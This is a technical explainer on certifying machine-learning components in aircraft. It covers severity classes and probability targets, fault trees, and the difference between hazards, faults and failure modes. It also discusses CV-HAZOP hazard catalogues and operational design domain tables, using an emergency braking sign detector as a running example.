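# Linking hazard catalogues to failure modes in the certification of machine-learning avionics

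## How aircraft systems are certified, and where machine learning enters

In aircraft certification, a manufacturer shows an aviation authority that a design meets the airworthiness regulations. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. For the systems of large passenger aircraft, both apply regulation 25.1309, which requires equipment to work properly in the aircraft's operating conditions and failures with worse effects to be rarer. The FAA's August amendment, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), standardised the criteria for judging whether aircraft systems, including flight controls and powerplants, meet these requirements. The accompanying advisory circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to comply, but a manufacturer may propose another.

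The standards behind this process were written for equipment that people build or program to meet specified requirements, whereas a trained model gets its behaviour from data. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from Airbus, Thales and other manufacturers, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) concluded that the existing standards cover some features of machine learning poorly. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) expected the regulation itself to need no change for models that finish training before installation, and located the gaps in the standards that support it.

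### Severity classes and probability targets

Safety assessment is based on failure conditions. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft or its occupants that results from one or more failures, taking into account the flight phase, the weather and outside events. Each failure condition receives one of five severity classes. The class determines the safety objective, which is the highest acceptable average probability of the condition, and the development assurance level, which sets how rigorous the development work must be.

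| Severity | Typical effect | May be no more likely than | Target per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | None | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to work reliably, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ | B |
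| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ | A |

Engineers expect a "probable" condition to occur at least once in the life of each aircraft, and a "remote" one to occur several times across a number of aircraft of the type. An "extremely remote" condition may occur a few times in the life of the whole fleet, and an "extremely improbable" one is never expected to occur. The numerical targets are orders of magnitude, and the FAA allows a calculated value to exceed the target by a factor of two for a remote condition and by a factor of three for the two rarer classes. Manufacturers need not calculate probabilities for minor conditions.

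The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents occurred about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from aircraft systems. That gave 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ for each. The target therefore rests on two round estimates and an assumed count. The FAA does not treat it as an accident-rate goal. Meeting it in a calculation is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur, and a low calculated probability does not generally justify a design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe.

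To obtain the average probability of a failure condition per flight hour, engineers normally calculate its probability on a typical flight and divide by the length of that flight in hours. For conditions that matter only in one phase, such as landing or taxiing, under the circular they divide by one hour instead, so that hours of cruise do not lower the figure for a risk that lasts only a few minutes. For example, if such a condition has a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per flight and the typical flight lasts four hours, ordinary averaging would give 10⁻⁷, which meets the target for a hazardous condition. Dividing by one hour gives 4 × 10⁻⁷, which misses the target.

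### The assessments in order

Two documents from SAE International, an engineering standards body, organise the work. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and systems, and ARP4761A covers the safety assessment that runs alongside it. Engineers draw the process as a V. They break the aircraft's functions into systems and the systems into items (individual pieces of hardware or software) down the left arm, then put the items together and verify each level up the right arm.

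The functional hazard assessment comes first, for the whole aircraft and then for each system. Experts consider each function and determine what would happen if it were absent or wrong in each phase of flight. They record the failure conditions, effects and mitigations in a table and classify each condition by severity. Bad weather can make a condition more severe, while a second system that performs the same function can reduce its severity. The assessment concerns what a system does, not how its parts do it, so it can be applied to systems that are complex internally. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complex, but it has only a few kinds of potential failure: false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. Experts can assess a learned detector in much the same way.

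*Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, a paper by Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues from NASA's Ames Research Center, points out that a poor functional hazard assessment leads to the wrong requirements, and a system can then pass rigorous tests and still be unsafe. The paper also describes a difficulty with automating pilots' tasks. The traditional approach treats a pilot's failure to notice a danger outside the aircraft as human error, which is a matter of pilot qualification. If a machine takes over that task, the same failure becomes a matter of design safety, and the assessment has to cover many more conditions outside the aircraft.

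Next, in the preliminary system safety assessment, engineers work out how failures of parts in the proposed design could cause each failure condition. They use the result to divide the safety objective among the parts. If a major failure condition has a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour and any one of four items could cause it alone, each item might receive a quarter of that limit, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. A machine-learning component first enters the analysis here, as an item with its own share, because the functional hazard assessment covered only functions.

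The system safety assessment then checks the finished design against its requirements. An aircraft safety assessment considers all the systems together, because failure conditions that are minor or major separately can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. The depth of analysis depends on severity. For a major failure condition, close similarity to equipment with a satisfactory service history is usually acceptable evidence. A hazardous or catastrophic condition normally needs a detailed assessment that combines engineering judgement with quantitative analysis. A new kind of learned function has no service history, so arguing from similarity is of little help in certifying it.

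### Working up from parts and down from accidents

Failure modes and effects analysis starts at the bottom, with a part and the specific ways in which it can fail, and works upward to the consequences. For a sensor that measures hydraulic pressure, an entry might read:

- Failure mode: the reading sticks at its last value.
- Effect: pressure later falls without a warning, and the crew do not know of it.

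Fault tree analysis starts at the top, with an unwanted event, and works down to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The first edition of the circular, FAA (1982), called this the "how could it happen" approach. For the same warning, now with two sensors, the tree might read:

- Top event: no warning when pressure falls.
- Causes: (sensor A stuck AND sensor B stuck) OR warning light dead.

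An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of independent events, and an OR gate roughly adds them when they are small. If each sensor sticks with a probability of 10⁻⁴ on a given flight and the light fails with a probability of 10⁻⁶, the top event has a probability of about 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁶, or 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, nearly all of it from the light. The multiplication is valid only if the sensors fail independently, which they would not if a shared power supply could disable both. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Engineers look for dependencies between failures in separate common-cause analyses.

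Analysts usually need both fault trees and bottom-up analysis. A bottom-up analysis tends to identify only the dominant failure modes, and listing every part failure is impractical for modern microcircuits, so analysts examine functions instead. A fault tree can lead them to an obscure failure that would defeat an otherwise sound design, and the bottom-up analysis supplies the lowest-level events in the tree.

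### Why hardware gets a probability and software does not

Engineers can assign a failure probability to a pressure sensor because sensors age and break, and service records show how often. Software does not wear out, so when a program produces a wrong result, the cause is a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code that was present from the first flight. The circular calls such a mistake an error and distinguishes it from the failure it may cause.

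Engineers once tested systems exhaustively to find errors, but this is impossible or impractical for complex, integrated systems because nobody can determine all the states or run all the tests. They instead use development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors, with more of it where the consequences of an error are worse. The development assurance level runs from E, the least demanding, to A, the most. As Delseny and colleagues describe, the level depends on the severity of those consequences and on the architecture, which may protect the aircraft from errors in a single item. The standard DO-178C sets out the activities for software, and DO-254 sets out those for electronic hardware.

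Hardware receives both a failure probability and an assurance level, because a circuit can break and its designer can also make a mistake. Conventional software receives only an assurance level. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) notes that the prevailing guidelines intentionally avoid failure probabilities for software, and that fault trees by convention leave out errors in conventional software. This omission reflects a judgement that disciplined development gives adequate confidence where a probability would not be meaningful, and does not imply that the probability of failure is zero.

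Machine-learned software does not fit this division. Even when developers carry out every step as planned, a model will usually give wrong answers for some share of its inputs, and testers can estimate that share. Pai expects authorities to require both an assurance level and a quantitative safety objective for machine-learning components.

### Trained models and the conditions they work in

A trained model is a mathematical function f: X → Y that a learning algorithm has constructed from examples. X is the set of possible inputs, such as camera images, and Y is the set of possible outputs, such as "sign" and "no sign". In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with the correct answer, called its label. The algorithm adjusts the function's numerical parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. In offline training, the algorithm uses a fixed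 set of data and finishes before the system enters service.

According to Vidot and colleagues, developers in practice collect the data, remove inaccurate samples, label the rest and split them into three sets. They train the model on the first set, tune its settings with the second and keep the third for testing. Then they freeze the model. A frozen model is deterministic, so if it misreads an image once, it will misread that exact image every time. Both Vidot and colleagues and Delseny and colleagues restrict themselves to supervised offline learning as a reasonable first step towards certification. A model that kept learning in flight would differ from the one the authority had examined.

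A machine-learning component, which EASA calls a "constituent", consists of one or more trained models, the hardware and software that run them, and any pre-processing and post-processing. For the safety assessment, it is one item with one assurance level and one safety objective.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range and distribution of conditions in which the component has to work. The distribution is needed because the component's overall error rate depends on how often each condition occurs. For example, a sign detector that reads well in clear air and badly in fog will have a low error rate at a desert airport, but the same model will have a much higher one on a foggy coast.

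The ODD is hard to specify. Vidot and colleagues use runway detection as an example. No text or conventional model can describe every way a runway may look under different sensors, weather and light, so developers use millions of images to complete the specification. They must then describe the ODD thoroughly enough and show that the images represent it. Performance suffers if the images do not. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the data that a system meets in use, and notes that learned vision favours common cases at the expense of rare ones. An automatic check could stop the system from operating outside its ODD, but a check that relies on learned vision will also make errors.

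The standard DO-160 defines laboratory conditions and procedures for testing whether avionics equipment survives and keeps working under temperature, vibration, lightning and similar stresses. These tests do not show whether a machine-learning model works correctly across its operational design domain (ODD). A camera can pass all of them and deliver a sharp picture of a sign half covered in snow, and the model may still fail to recognise the sign.

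Regulation 25.1309 covers more than these tests, since it requires systems to function properly in the external conditions that an aircraft can reasonably be expected to meet. But the FAA limits the severity of those conditions to what certification standards and precedent have established, and gives turbulence, radiated fields, lightning and precipitation as examples. Its table of accepted probabilities for environmental conditions lets an engineer use 10⁻² per flight, or 3 × 10⁻³ from newer data, for a crosswind above 20 knots at take-off or landing. The table also lists icing, gusts and extreme cold, though some entries lack an accepted figure, and it has no entries for low sun, fog or obscured signs. A manufacturer that wants credit for the rarity of a condition with no accepted figure has to supply statistically valid data or supporting service experience.

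### An emergency braking system

An aircraft emergency braking system, which Pai adapts from an earlier published design, contains all the parts described so far. It warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a restricted area marked by a No Entry sign. A forward-facing camera films the scene, and pre-processing turns the video into images of the type on which the model trained. The sign detector, a deep neural network running on the aircraft's hardware, reports a detection or a non-detection for each image. Confirmation logic examines 12 of these results at a time and confirms the sign if enough of them, in any order, are detections. The braking controller then sends an alert to the crew through the flight warning system, or a signal to the brakes. The machine-learning component consists of the pre-processing, detector and confirmation logic, but not the camera or the controller.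 Pai gives a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (about 15 metres per second), a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and a maximum required detection distance of 85 metres. At that speed the aircraft covers roughly 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 while it brakes, which leaves about 19 metres, or a little over a second, for finding and confirming the sign. The pilots' own lookout remains the primary safeguard, and the alert is an additional one for when they are distracted.

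## What counts as a hazard, a cause and a failure mode

Engineers use the word "hazard" for both outcomes and causes. In the safety assessment of aircraft systems, a hazard is an outcome. Pai equates the failure conditions of civil aviation with what other safety-critical industries call hazards. Many catalogues for learned systems use the word for a circumstance that may lead a model to err, such as low sun or mislabelled training images.

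Aviation documents about managing safety in an organisation, rather than certifying a design, also use the causal sense. The US federal regulation on safety management defines a hazard as a condition or object that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an incident or accident. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives two definitions in a hazard catalogue because expert groups had not agreed on one. Under both, a hazard is something that could lead to harm. Confusingly, "hazardous" is also the name of the second most severe class of failure condition.

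### Why one table cannot hold both

Suppose an analyst lists low sun, snow-covered signs, mislabelled images and loss of the alert as four hazards of the emergency braking system, and must then assign each a severity. Loss of the alert without the crew's knowledge is a minor failure condition in Pai's example. Low sun has no severity of its own, because it does no harm if the aircraft is parked, if the detector still works or if the pilots see the sign themselves.

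The analyst then enters the permitted probability, which for a minor condition is 10⁻³ per flight hour. This limit makes sense for loss of the alert but not for low sun, which is far more common and which no design change can make rarer. If the analyst instead applies the limit to lost alerts from each of the three causes separately, the system can lose the alert up to three times as often as the limit permits even though every row meets its target. The fourth row counts the same losses again.

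A table by Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén, in *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, avoids this problem. It covers an imaginary landing aid that uses neural networks to find runway lights, surfaces and markings for a pilot descending in poor visibility. All four rows are failure conditions:

- The aid has found no reference object when the aircraft reaches the height at which the pilot must decide whether to land. The pilot abandons the landing and climbs away (minor).
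- The aid loses the object below that height (major).
- The aid loses the object in the last 100 feet (hazardous).
- The aid matches an object to the wrong item in its airport database, and the pilot, who cannot detect the mistake, may fly into the ground (catastrophic).

Fog has no row in the table, although the aid is meant for use in fog. Forsberg and colleagues discuss weather under the operational design domain and the training data. The network's missed and false detections appear in the fault trees, below the failure conditions. A missed detection can contribute to a minor, major or hazardous condition depending on the aircraft's height, so, like fog, it has no fixed severity.

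Separate names for the causes and the outcomes prevent this confusion. For the emergency braking system, they apply as follows:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue entry: environmental hazard | A circumstance in the scene or around the sensor | Snow covers half of a No Entry sign |
| Catalogue entry: algorithmic hazard | A circumstance in the data, training, model or implementation | The training images include no snow-covered signs |
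| Failure mode | The manner in which an item fails, seen at its output | The detector misses the sign |
| Failure condition | A state of the aircraft or its occupants, classified by severity | The crew receive no alert and do not know that it is missing |

### Fault, error and failure

Computer scientists have an established vocabulary for the steps between a cause and its outcome. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until an input or an environmental condition activates it.

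If developers train the sign detector without any snow-covered signs, the model's parameters may not respond properly to such signs, which is a fault. The fault stays dormant in clear weather. When the camera films a sign half covered in snow, the network computes wrong internal values, which are errors, and reports "no sign", which is a failure of the detector.

The sequence then repeats one level up, because a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. If the detector finds the sign in enough of the other images, the confirmation logic confirms it anyway and the error does not propagate. Otherwise the machine-learning component fails to report the sign, the braking controller sends no alert and the failure condition occurs.

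"Failure" is therefore ambiguous unless the engineer names the item that failed. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes tests of a neural network that locates runways in flight simulator images. A failure in these tests is a missed runway. The resulting probability describes the detector's output on approach, so it is not directly comparable with a safety objective such as 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which applies to a state of the aircraft.

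Avižienis and colleagues also classify the ways a service can fail. Missing a sign or reporting one that is not there is a content failure. Confirming a real sign when the aircraft no longer has room to stop is a timing failure, even though the answer is correct. Failures also differ in whether the system signals them. A missed sign is unsignalled, because the crew receive nothing, just as they would if there were no sign.

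"Error" has at least three meanings in this field:

| Where the term is used | Meaning of "error" | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification, in the FAA's definition | A mistake by people who develop, fly or maintain the aircraft | Nobody collected images of snow-covered signs |
| Dependable computing, in Avižienis and colleagues' definition | An incorrect part of the system's state | The network holds wrong internal values for a snowy image |
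| Machine learning | The difference between a model's output and the right answer | The output is "no sign" and the label is "sign" |

The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended". This fits a broken pressure sensor better than a detector that never recognised snow-covered signs. However, the FAA's definition of a failure condition covers conditions that either failures or errors cause or contribute to. A mistake in a requirement can therefore lead to a failure condition even when every part works as specified.

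Avižienis and colleagues would call that outcome a failure, because they judge a system against its function rather than the written description of it. A service that complies with its specification but is unacceptable to its users has failed, and the specification contains a fault. They acknowledge that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was a failure.

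### Triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies

The car industry needed terms for dangerous behaviour in a system with no broken parts. Its functional safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise from malfunctions. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) points out that a system can comply with that standard and still be hazardous because it perceives its surroundings poorly. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) says that it deals with incomplete requirements and technical limitations, which generally fall outside ISO 26262.

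ISO 21448 calls a weakness in the system a functional insufficiency and the situation that exposes it a triggering condition. A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, give examples of both for a detector in a car. The specification is insufficient if it sets a detection range too short for the operational design domain, and the performance is insufficient if the detector finds too few obstacles. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) also lists limited computing power, radar range and steering capability, so the concept applies to conventional equipment as well as learned models.

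*Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) quotes a further term from the standard, "potential triggering condition", which means a condition that nobody has yet shown to provoke the system's reaction. An environmental hazard in a catalogue is a potential triggering condition when an analyst first applies it to a new system. For the sign detector, fog remains one until tests show that it makes the detector miss signs in a way that affects safety.

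An algorithmic hazard, such as mislabelled images, is a possible source of a functional insufficiency. It is not a triggering condition, because the images are not part of the scene. A catalogue that lists fog next to mislabelled images therefore contains two kinds of cause, and an accident may need both. If developers label foggy signs as background, the model may learn to ignore them, but this will make it miss a sign only when there is fog. Treating the two entries as independent causes of a missed detection would overlook this interaction.

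The automotive terms describe almost the same pair of ideas as a dormant fault and the input that activates it. They are useful because they name the situation separately, so analysts can list situations and test them one by one. They also let analysts avoid calling ordinary weather a fault.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds that the standard's definitions of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions are circular. Both concepts explain hazardous behaviour, but the standard defines them by their contribution to it. Aircraft engineers can avoid much of this difficulty because they classify failure conditions before they look for causes in the design.

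Czarnecki and Kuwajima refine the automotive model in two ways that also apply to taxiing aircraft. First, they distinguish conditions that change what the sensors receive from conditions that determine whether dangerous behaviour leads to harm. An obstacle's colour affects the camera image, road friction affects the harm, and the obstacle's presence affects both. Second, they consider how errors accumulate over time. A car can compensate for one missed detection by braking harder a moment later, but it may hit the obstacle after many in a row, so the hazardous event in this case is a pattern of errors.

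### Hazard contribution modes

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies a component's outputs by how they contribute to a hazardous state, whether or not they count as failures. These hazard contribution modes include dangerous outputs that meet every requirement and are correct by the standard developers use to judge the model, but exclude harmless failure modes. Smith and colleagues therefore intend analysts to use them alongside failure modes and effects analysis, not in place of it.

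They compare each output with a reference value. This is the true answer if there is one, or otherwise the best answer according to the objective that the model was trained to pursue. Three limits then apply:

- The accuracy bound determines how close the output must be to the reference value to count as accurate.
- The requirement determines how far off the output may be before the component has failed.
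- The safety threshold determines when the output can put the system into a hazardous state. Engineers derive it from the safety limits of the whole system.

Accuracy here is a property of one output, not the percentage of correct answers in a test.

Smith and colleagues' figure shows five sizes of error, ε₁ to ε₅, without numbers. As an invented example, suppose a component estimates the distance to a No Entry sign 60 metres away. An estimate is accurate if it is within 3 metres of the truth and meets the requirement if it is within 8 metres. Overestimates delay braking, so any estimate more than 2 metres too long is unsafe.

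| Error | Estimate | Accurate | Meets requirement | Safe | Hazard contribution mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε₁ | 55 m | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| ε₂ | 61 m | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| ε₃ | 62.5 m | Yes | Yes | No | Accurate |
| ε₄ | 66 m | No | Yes | No | With error |
| ε₅ | 70 m | No | No | No | With error |

An estimate of 50 metres would fail the requirement but still be safe, because the aircraft would brake early. It would therefore be a failure but not a hazard contribution mode. Smith and colleagues' wider classification includes this case, but the five errors do not.

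The outputs with errors ε₃ and ε₄ are unsafe but meet the requirement, so the requirement is too loose. If the developers forbade overestimates of more than 2 metres, both outputs would count as failures and ordinary failure analysis could record them. The additional modes are therefore most useful where developers cannot write the safety limit into the component's requirement, as is often the case with machine learning. Smith and colleagues also note that simple ranges like these may not suit classification. For example, a detector that reports only "sign" or "no sign" has no numerical error to compare with a range.

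They divide the outputs further into expected and unexpected, which gives four modes:

| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A lane-keeping system correctly locates markings that road workers have removed, and follows them | Sensor errors make lane boundaries seem farther away than they are, and the car leaves its lane |
| **Unexpected** | A collision-avoidance system turns left, the best action according to its training, where the rules require a right turn | A detector with good test results misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

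An output is expected if it is consistent with what developers saw when they validated the model, and unexpected if they neither saw nor anticipated it. The danger is much the same, but the remedies differ. Developers can largely prevent dangerous expected outputs through better training data, training objectives and tests. For unexpected outputs, they rely more on monitoring in operation and on backup systems. Smith and colleagues suggest a shift in the data and inadequate validation as causes of unexpected outputs.

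The boundary between expected and unexpected behaviour is not sharp. Developers whose training data omitted removed lane markings might well be surprised by the lane-keeping system's behaviour. Smith and colleagues still call that behaviour expected. They associate this failure mode with conditions that the safety analysis identified but that developers did not carry over into the data or the training objective. On that reading, if nobody connects a catalogue entry to the training data, the system could produce an expected and accurate output that causes an accident.

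### Whether anything failed

In the lane-keeping example, the system finds the removed markings and measures its distance from them correctly. If it is required to locate lane markings, it has done so, but its function is to keep the car in its lane, and the car may drift into the next one. By Avižienis and colleagues' definition, the lane-keeping service has failed and its specification contains a fault. In automotive terms, the removed markings are the triggering condition, and the specification is insufficient because it does not state which markings count.

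Whether the output counts as an error also depends on how people labelled the images. It is accurate if they labelled every visible line as a marking, but a false detection if they labelled only the lines currently in force. "Accurate but hazardous" can therefore describe a mistake in the choice of reference value, which a review of the labelling rules might reveal before any test of the model does.

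The collision-avoidance system has no correct answer to compare its output against. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Turning left can avoid a collision, and it earned the highest reward in training. But when two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the air require both to turn right. If the other pilot obeys and the learned system turns left, both aircraft move to the same side and may collide.

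Judged by the reward alone, the component did not fail. If the requirements include the rules of the air, it failed to meet them. If they do not, the developers made an error in the requirements, which can contribute to a failure condition under the FAA's definition. The aircraft is in equal danger either way, but in the first case the developers must change the model to meet an existing requirement, and in the second they must first change the requirements.

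Suppose a landing aid detects a runway that the airport closed that morning, and guides the pilot towards it. The detector worked correctly, because its task is to find runways. Retraining it on more pictures of runways would not help if the closure is not visible from the air. However, the landing aid as a whole has failed if its function is to find a runway that is available for landing.

A cross-check against a database might not catch this. Forsberg and colleagues' landing aid compares the network's detections with a stored airport layout, which they assume is updated about every 28 days. In their fault tree, the pilot receives invalid data only if the network's information is wrong and the stored data are corrupt or out of date. In the closed-runway case, the network's detection is correct and would match the stored layout. The fault tree has no branch for a correct detection that misleads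 the pilot.

The emergency braking system could produce a similar result, a false alert from a correct detection, if the camera detected a No Entry sign that applied only to a neighbouring taxiway. Pai's assessment includes malfunction of the alert as a failure condition, but an analyst who worked upwards only from missed and false detections would miss this cause of it.

Smith and colleagues do not claim that their four modes, or the causes and remedies they list, are complete. They also leave out interactions between components, though they acknowledge that a component's contribution to a hazard often depends on them. This is a substantial limit in the cases above, where the left turn is dangerous because of what the other aircraft does, and the closed runway misleads the pilot because no other part of the system supplies the missing information. An analyst can use the modes to spot an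 accurate output that may be dangerous, but must still analyse the particular system and its surroundings to work out the output's effect.

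## What hazard catalogues for learned systems contain

Analysts can find environmental hazards by following light from its source to the camera and asking what could go wrong at each step, or by going through the operating conditions in the operational design domain (ODD). They can find algorithmic hazards by asking what could go wrong in the steps of building a model, such as labelling and training. Researchers have also begun to generate scenarios from reports of past aviation incidents.

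### Guide words and parameters

Engineers first developed hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) for chemical plants. A team of experts divides a system into parts and lists the parameters that describe each part, such as the flow in a pipe. They then combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For each combination, they ask what it could mean, what could cause it and what would follow. "No flow", for example, might mean that a valve has stuck shut and a tank downstream will run dry.

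In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision in general, not to one product. They preferred it to fault trees and to failure modes and effects analysis because analysts can use it with little knowledge of the system and can draw ideas from the guide words. Their model follows the flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets objects and reaches the observer, a camera. The camera turns the light into digital data, and an algorithm extracts an answer. Any circumstance that causes a loss of information along the way counts as a hazard. They record each hazard where it first occurs, so low sun is listed under the light source even though its effect appears in the detector's output.

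The model has seven locations. A shorter account by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger has five, because it treats single objects and groups of objects as one location, and the camera's optics and electronics as another. One entry from each of the seven looks like this:

| Location | Parameter | Guide word | Deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
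| Medium | Particles | Close | Particles are very close to the camera | The algorithm confuses them with real objects |
| Object | Size | Part of | Only part of the object is visible | The algorithm does not recognise it correctly |
| Objects | Positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The algorithm confuses one with another |
| Camera optics | Aperture | Where else | Reflections between lenses project the aperture's outline | The algorithm takes the outline for an object |
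| Camera electronics | Exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Details disappear in dark areas |
| Algorithm | Runtime environment | Other than | A different version of a program starts | The perception results are wrong |

Seven of the 17 guide words are standard in any HAZOP: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Zendel and colleagues adapted or added the other ten to cover space and time, counting each pair, such as "close" and "remote", as one guide word. For instance, they used "temporal periodic" to identify the hazard of a lamp that flickers 50 times a second, so that an image's brightness can depend on when the camera took it.

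The seven locations have 52 parameters in total, which gives 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. The experts produced 947 distinct, meaningful entries from these, because some combinations had several meanings and others had none. "Close" and "remote", for example, do not apply to the camera's electronics. The exercise took a year, with at least three authors working through each location, then comparing and discussing their results.

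The published checklist is longer, with 1,470 entries according to *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023). That total includes rows with no content of their own. In an annotated copy of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, some rows contain only the word "missing" or a reference to another row. A manufacturer that reports how many entries it has considered should therefore state which count it used.

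### One entry from guide word to text

Entry 45 of the checklist covers low sun. The analysts built it up as follows:

1. Location: light sources.
2. Parameter: position.
3. Guide word: "in front of".
4. Meaning: the light source is part of the scene, in front of the observer.
5. Consequence: the observer can see the light source directly.
6. Risk: parts of the image are overexposed.

For the emergency braking system, this entry describes an aircraft taxiing towards a low sun. Pixels around the sun reach their maximum value, and a No Entry sign in that part of the image may lose the contrast between its red face and white bar. The next three entries cover reflections from the camera's optics, false rays, and blooming, in which bright areas spread into neighbouring areas.

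The guide word "behind" leads to a less obvious case, in which a light source behind the camera may make reflective surfaces parallel to the image plane appear overexposed. A No Entry sign facing the aircraft is roughly parallel to the image plane, so a low sun behind the aircraft could also wash it out. An analyst who had just listed "glare" might have thought only of sun in the lens.

Entry 45 lists only overexposure as the result, not whether the detector would miss the sign. Other entries include the algorithm's failure. Entry 299, for example, lists a false negative, in which the algorithm misses an object so far away that it covers only a few pixels and merges into the background. The last column of the checklist therefore mixes damage to the image with failure modes of the algorithm, and an analyst has to separate them before using either in a safety assessment.

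The entries are also general, so experts must adapt them to a task, a step that Zendel calls concretisation. For stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching two camera images, six experts reviewed the 947 entries, kept 289 as relevant, rejected 552 and could not decide on 106 from the available test data. They also made about a fifth of the relevant entries more specific. A team working on the sign detector would have to repeat this work. A surface without texture, for example, is a serious problem for matching two images but may matter little to a detector that looks for a red disc.

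Zendel and colleagues tested whether the entries describe real difficulties. Evaluators marked the areas of test images that matched relevant entries, and six stereo algorithms then processed the images. The share of wrong pixels was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the marked areas as in the whole image, depending on the algorithm and dataset. Randomly placed boxes of similar size had about the same share of wrong pixels as the whole image, so the size of the marked areas did not explain the difference.

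This is good evidence that the marked areas were difficult, at least for two of the three datasets. The third lacked correct answers for more than half of its pixels, and its results were erratic. The experiment could not test entries that did not occur in the images, and all six algorithms were conventional stereo methods, not trained detectors. The study also had no experts mark difficult areas without the checklist, so it does not show how much the guide words add to an expert's own judgement.

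### Lists built from the operational design domain

Developers must already define a machine-learning component's operational design domain (ODD), and they can also use it to identify environmental hazards. EASA uses "operational domain" for the operating conditions of the whole system and "ODD" for those of the machine-learning component. The car industry uses "ODD" for the whole system.

EASA requires both descriptions but does not prescribe how to write them. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a method that adapts a table format an ISO standard introduced for automated cars. They sort conditions into scenery (things that stay in place), environment (such as weather) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the aircraft itself). For the component's ODD,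 they add a group for influences from the rest of the system.

Each row gives an attribute, its permitted values and whether the ODD includes or excludes them. Two further columns record how often the values are likely to occur and which sensor or other part of the system supplies the data. An invented table for the sign detector might begin:

| Group | Attribute | Status | Value | Distribution | Source |
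|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Share of sign covered by snow | Included | 0–30% | Mostly 0%, from winter surveys | Camera image, indirectly |
| Environment | Visibility | Included | 150 m or more | Airport weather records | Camera image, indirectly |
| Environment | Visibility | Excluded | Below 150 m | None | Camera image, indirectly |
| Environment | Sun in the camera's view | Included | Yes or no | Calculated from taxi routes and times | Camera image, indirectly |
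| Dynamic elements | Taxiing speed | Included | 0–30 knots | Recorded taxi runs | Aircraft speed sensor |
| Rest of the system | Exposure time | Included | 1–10 ms | Camera test runs | Camera |

The detector receives only images, with no separate measurements of visibility or the amount of snow. Werner and colleagues still want developers to record these attributes while collecting data, because developers otherwise cannot show that the training images cover them.

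An ODD row describes a condition in which the component has to work, whether or not the condition is difficult. To derive catalogue entries from these rows, the analyst must identify which permitted values could cause the model to make errors. Values near a limit, such as a sign 30% covered in snow, are obvious candidates. Excluded values can also become entries because the component may still encounter them. For example, fog may thicken while the aircraft is taxiing, and the detector may be left on.

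Combinations of conditions are harder to list. In the format used by Werner and colleagues, an included value must be acceptable together with every other included value. If the developers of the sign detector divide snow cover into three bands, permitted visibility into four, sun into two, speed into three and exposure into three, the ODD includes 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 216 combinations. These include a partly covered sign in poor visibility with the sun in view, which does not appear in any single row.

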